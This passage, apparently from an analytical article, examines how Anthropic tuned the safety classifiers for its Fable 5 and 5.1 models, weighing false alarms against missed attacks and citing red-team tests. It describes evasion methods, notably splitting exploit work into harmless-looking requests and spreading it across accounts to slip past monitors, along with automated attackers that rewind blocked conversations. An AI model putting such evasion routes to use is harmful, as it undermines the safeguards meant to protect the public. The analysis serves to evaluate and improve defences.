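The next revision made the classifiers stricter. After Amazon's researchers bypassed the safeguards and the government imposed export controls, Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company restored access on 1 July and acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

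If the original bypass was as minor as Anthropic said, blocking it prevented almost no direct harm from misuse, and the extra false alarms are hard to justify on that basis alone. But the miss had also contributed to the whole product being unavailable for more than two weeks. A developer who counts regulatory consequences will give a miss much more weight relative to a false alarm than one who counts only the harm to victims. A company should make clear whether it includes those consequences.

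Complaints usually lead developers to raise a threshold, because users notice refusals and seldom notice a successful attack on somebody else. In this case, a report about a miss had much more influence than ordinary complaints would have had. Both kinds of feedback help developers find specific faults, but neither measures an error rate. A developer who responds to whoever complained last may keep moving the threshold back and forth.

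### Fewer biology fallbacks

Fable 5 had been available with the broad biology classifier for about 40 days before the August update, not counting the suspension. Experts inside and outside Anthropic had advised on the rewritten rules. The update was meant to help people who asked about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, now Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for most professional research in biology.

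Anthropic attributed the 85% fall in fallbacks both to a change in the boundary and to a classifier that was better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones. The effect on misses depends heavily on how much each contributed. Suppose a classifier with the bell curves in the numerical example starts with a threshold that flags 25% of harmless requests and misses 1% of harmful ones. If the developer cuts false alarms by 85% just by raising the threshold, misses rise to 11%. If the developer also retrains the classifier so that harmful requests score 4 on average, misses rise only to about 1.3%.

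Anthropic's assurance that the new classifier would "generally" still catch harmful research fits either result.

### Fable 5.1 and the 60% cut

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* described the change as a 60% reduction in false positives. These are different quantities, since an intervention can be a correct flag. Axios also reported 85% fewer interventions in biology. This is probably the August improvement again, because the system card describes the biology safeguards as the same ones Anthropic used for Fable 5.

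Part of the cybersecurity change was a new rule that lets everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Fable 5.1 still blocks searches in compiled programs, where the person searching is more likely to be an attacker. Suppose 30 of every 100 interventions used to be for source-code searches. Allowing those searches removes 30 interventions even if the classifier hasn't improved. Improved detection or a smaller margin would then need to remove only another 30 to reach a 60% reduction.

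The evidence of improvement is better for defensive coding. Anthropic had always meant to allow this work, and Fable 5.1 blocked much less of it than Fable 5 did. The new classifiers also flagged every harmful example in the company's coverage test. When Anthropic reran both models on an updated set of tasks, an automated attacker was about as successful against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. A better classifier should produce this combination of fewer false alarms and similar resistance to attack.

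However, once a classifier catches every example, the coverage test can't detect a small loss of coverage or show how close the classifier came to missing some. A harder set of examples would be more informative. Anthropic kept a wider margin than it used for Opus 5, so the classifiers still flagged more defensive work than the Opus 5 classifiers did.

| Revision | What changed | False alarms | Evidence about misses |
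|---|---|---|---|
| AI research, June | Hidden weakening became a visible fallback | Anthropic warned of more | No rate in the company's statement |
| Cybersecurity, July | New classifier aimed at a reported bypass | More in routine coding | Over 99% of attempts with that bypass blocked |
| Biology, August | Rules, boundary and classifier | About 85% fewer fallbacks | Classifier "would still generally trigger" |
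| Cybersecurity, September | Rules and classifier | Roughly 60% fewer interventions for some users | All harmful test examples flagged, similar resistance to attack |

Anthropic trained a new classifier for the July revision, but the revision amounted to a stricter boundary, at least for ordinary coding. The August and September revisions each combined a change in the boundary with a change in the classifier. Only the September revision came with enough evidence to show that a better classifier was the more likely explanation for much of the gain.

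### How strong the evidence about misses was

Anthropic published much more about attacks on its cybersecurity safeguards than about their false alarms. Before the June launch, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs in which the model tried to write exploits for known vulnerabilities in a browser component. They missed only 0.7% of the runs, but the runs covered just 41 vulnerabilities and nobody was trying to evade the classifiers. The flags also came after an average of 27 turns, so the model had usually done some work by then.

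The tests with attackers were more demanding. An automated system could take up to 400 turns on each short hacking task and rewind the conversation whenever the classifiers blocked it. It completed 5% of the tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their ordinary safeguards. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks that worked on single tasks and none that worked across many. However, the competition used Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and participants couldn't rewind a conversation or automate their attacks through the API.

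AISI found a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a complete one. This suggests Fable 5's safeguards were much better at interrupting long attacks than at preventing every harmful answer.

Similar tests of Fable 5.1 exposed a problem that no threshold on single requests can solve. Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI safeguards, spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce known exploits. In ten sessions, testers split the work into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those sessions ended with a working exploit, but only with help from a weaker model. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch such requests would also block requests from many ordinary programmers. A monitor that reads whole conversations would do better, unless the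 attacker spreads the work over several accounts.

Another tester, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to try to get answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker got useful information for two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. By the rule of three, zero successes in 100 independent attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

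These tests support the claim that the chosen settings were difficult to break, but they don't show that looser settings would have been too weak. Showing that would require running the same attacks at several thresholds. If a margin half as wide had stopped just as many attacks, many of the complaints could have been avoided.

### What the methods would have advised at launch

A cost-ratio calculation could have supported the broad biology classifier, even though hardly any biology questions are dangerous. Suppose 1 in 10,000 biology requests was harmful and the classifier couldn't yet tell which. If answering a harmful request were 10,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, refusing every request would be no better than answering every request. But a fallback that was a tenth as bad as a refusal for harmless users and prevented 80% of the harm would prevent eight times as much harm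 as it caused. This argument no longer justifies a fallback for "What is protein?" once the classifier can recognise that question as harmless.

A strict false-alarm budget would have ruled out the launch settings. If biology questions were 2% of harmless traffic, flagging almost all of them would produce about 20 times as many false alarms as a 0.1% budget allows. Anthropic would have had to leave most of the subject unprotected or delay the launch until it had a better classifier. The budget would have spared biology users from fallbacks, but it would not have accounted for the danger of misuse or the harm from delay.

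Averaging over a range of costs would have favoured caution, because the highest plausible harm dominates the average. Minimax regret would also have favoured caution. In the numerical example, minimax regret flags about 29% of harmless traffic with the mild fallback just described, compared with 12% when the only response is a refusal. Both percentages depend on the assumed range of costs.

Although Anthropic said that misuse could be catastrophic, by June it was also counting the benefits of release, so its reasoning was closer to a comparison of regrets than to worst-case reasoning. A strict worst-case rule, based only on the worst misuse, would have kept the model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April.

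For cybersecurity, Anthropic came close to setting its threshold by working back from a threat scenario. It expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and it planned to detect and fix any remaining jailbreaks before people could use them at scale. In AISI's tests, the classifiers fell short of that standard on single questions, but the results for complete attacks were more encouraging. Whether the threshold was low enough therefore depends on how much damage an attacker can do with one answer. The launch announcement gives no comparable standard for biology, where Anthropic relied on blocking nearly the whole subject.

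None of these calculations accounts for changes to the threshold after launch. Users lose some value while a threshold is too low, but the company can raise it within weeks, whereas nobody can undo a catastrophe. This is a good reason to start with a wide margin, even if the best long-term margin is much narrower. The argument weakens the longer the strict setting lasts, and it doesn't establish how many additional misses to accept when the company relaxes the setting.
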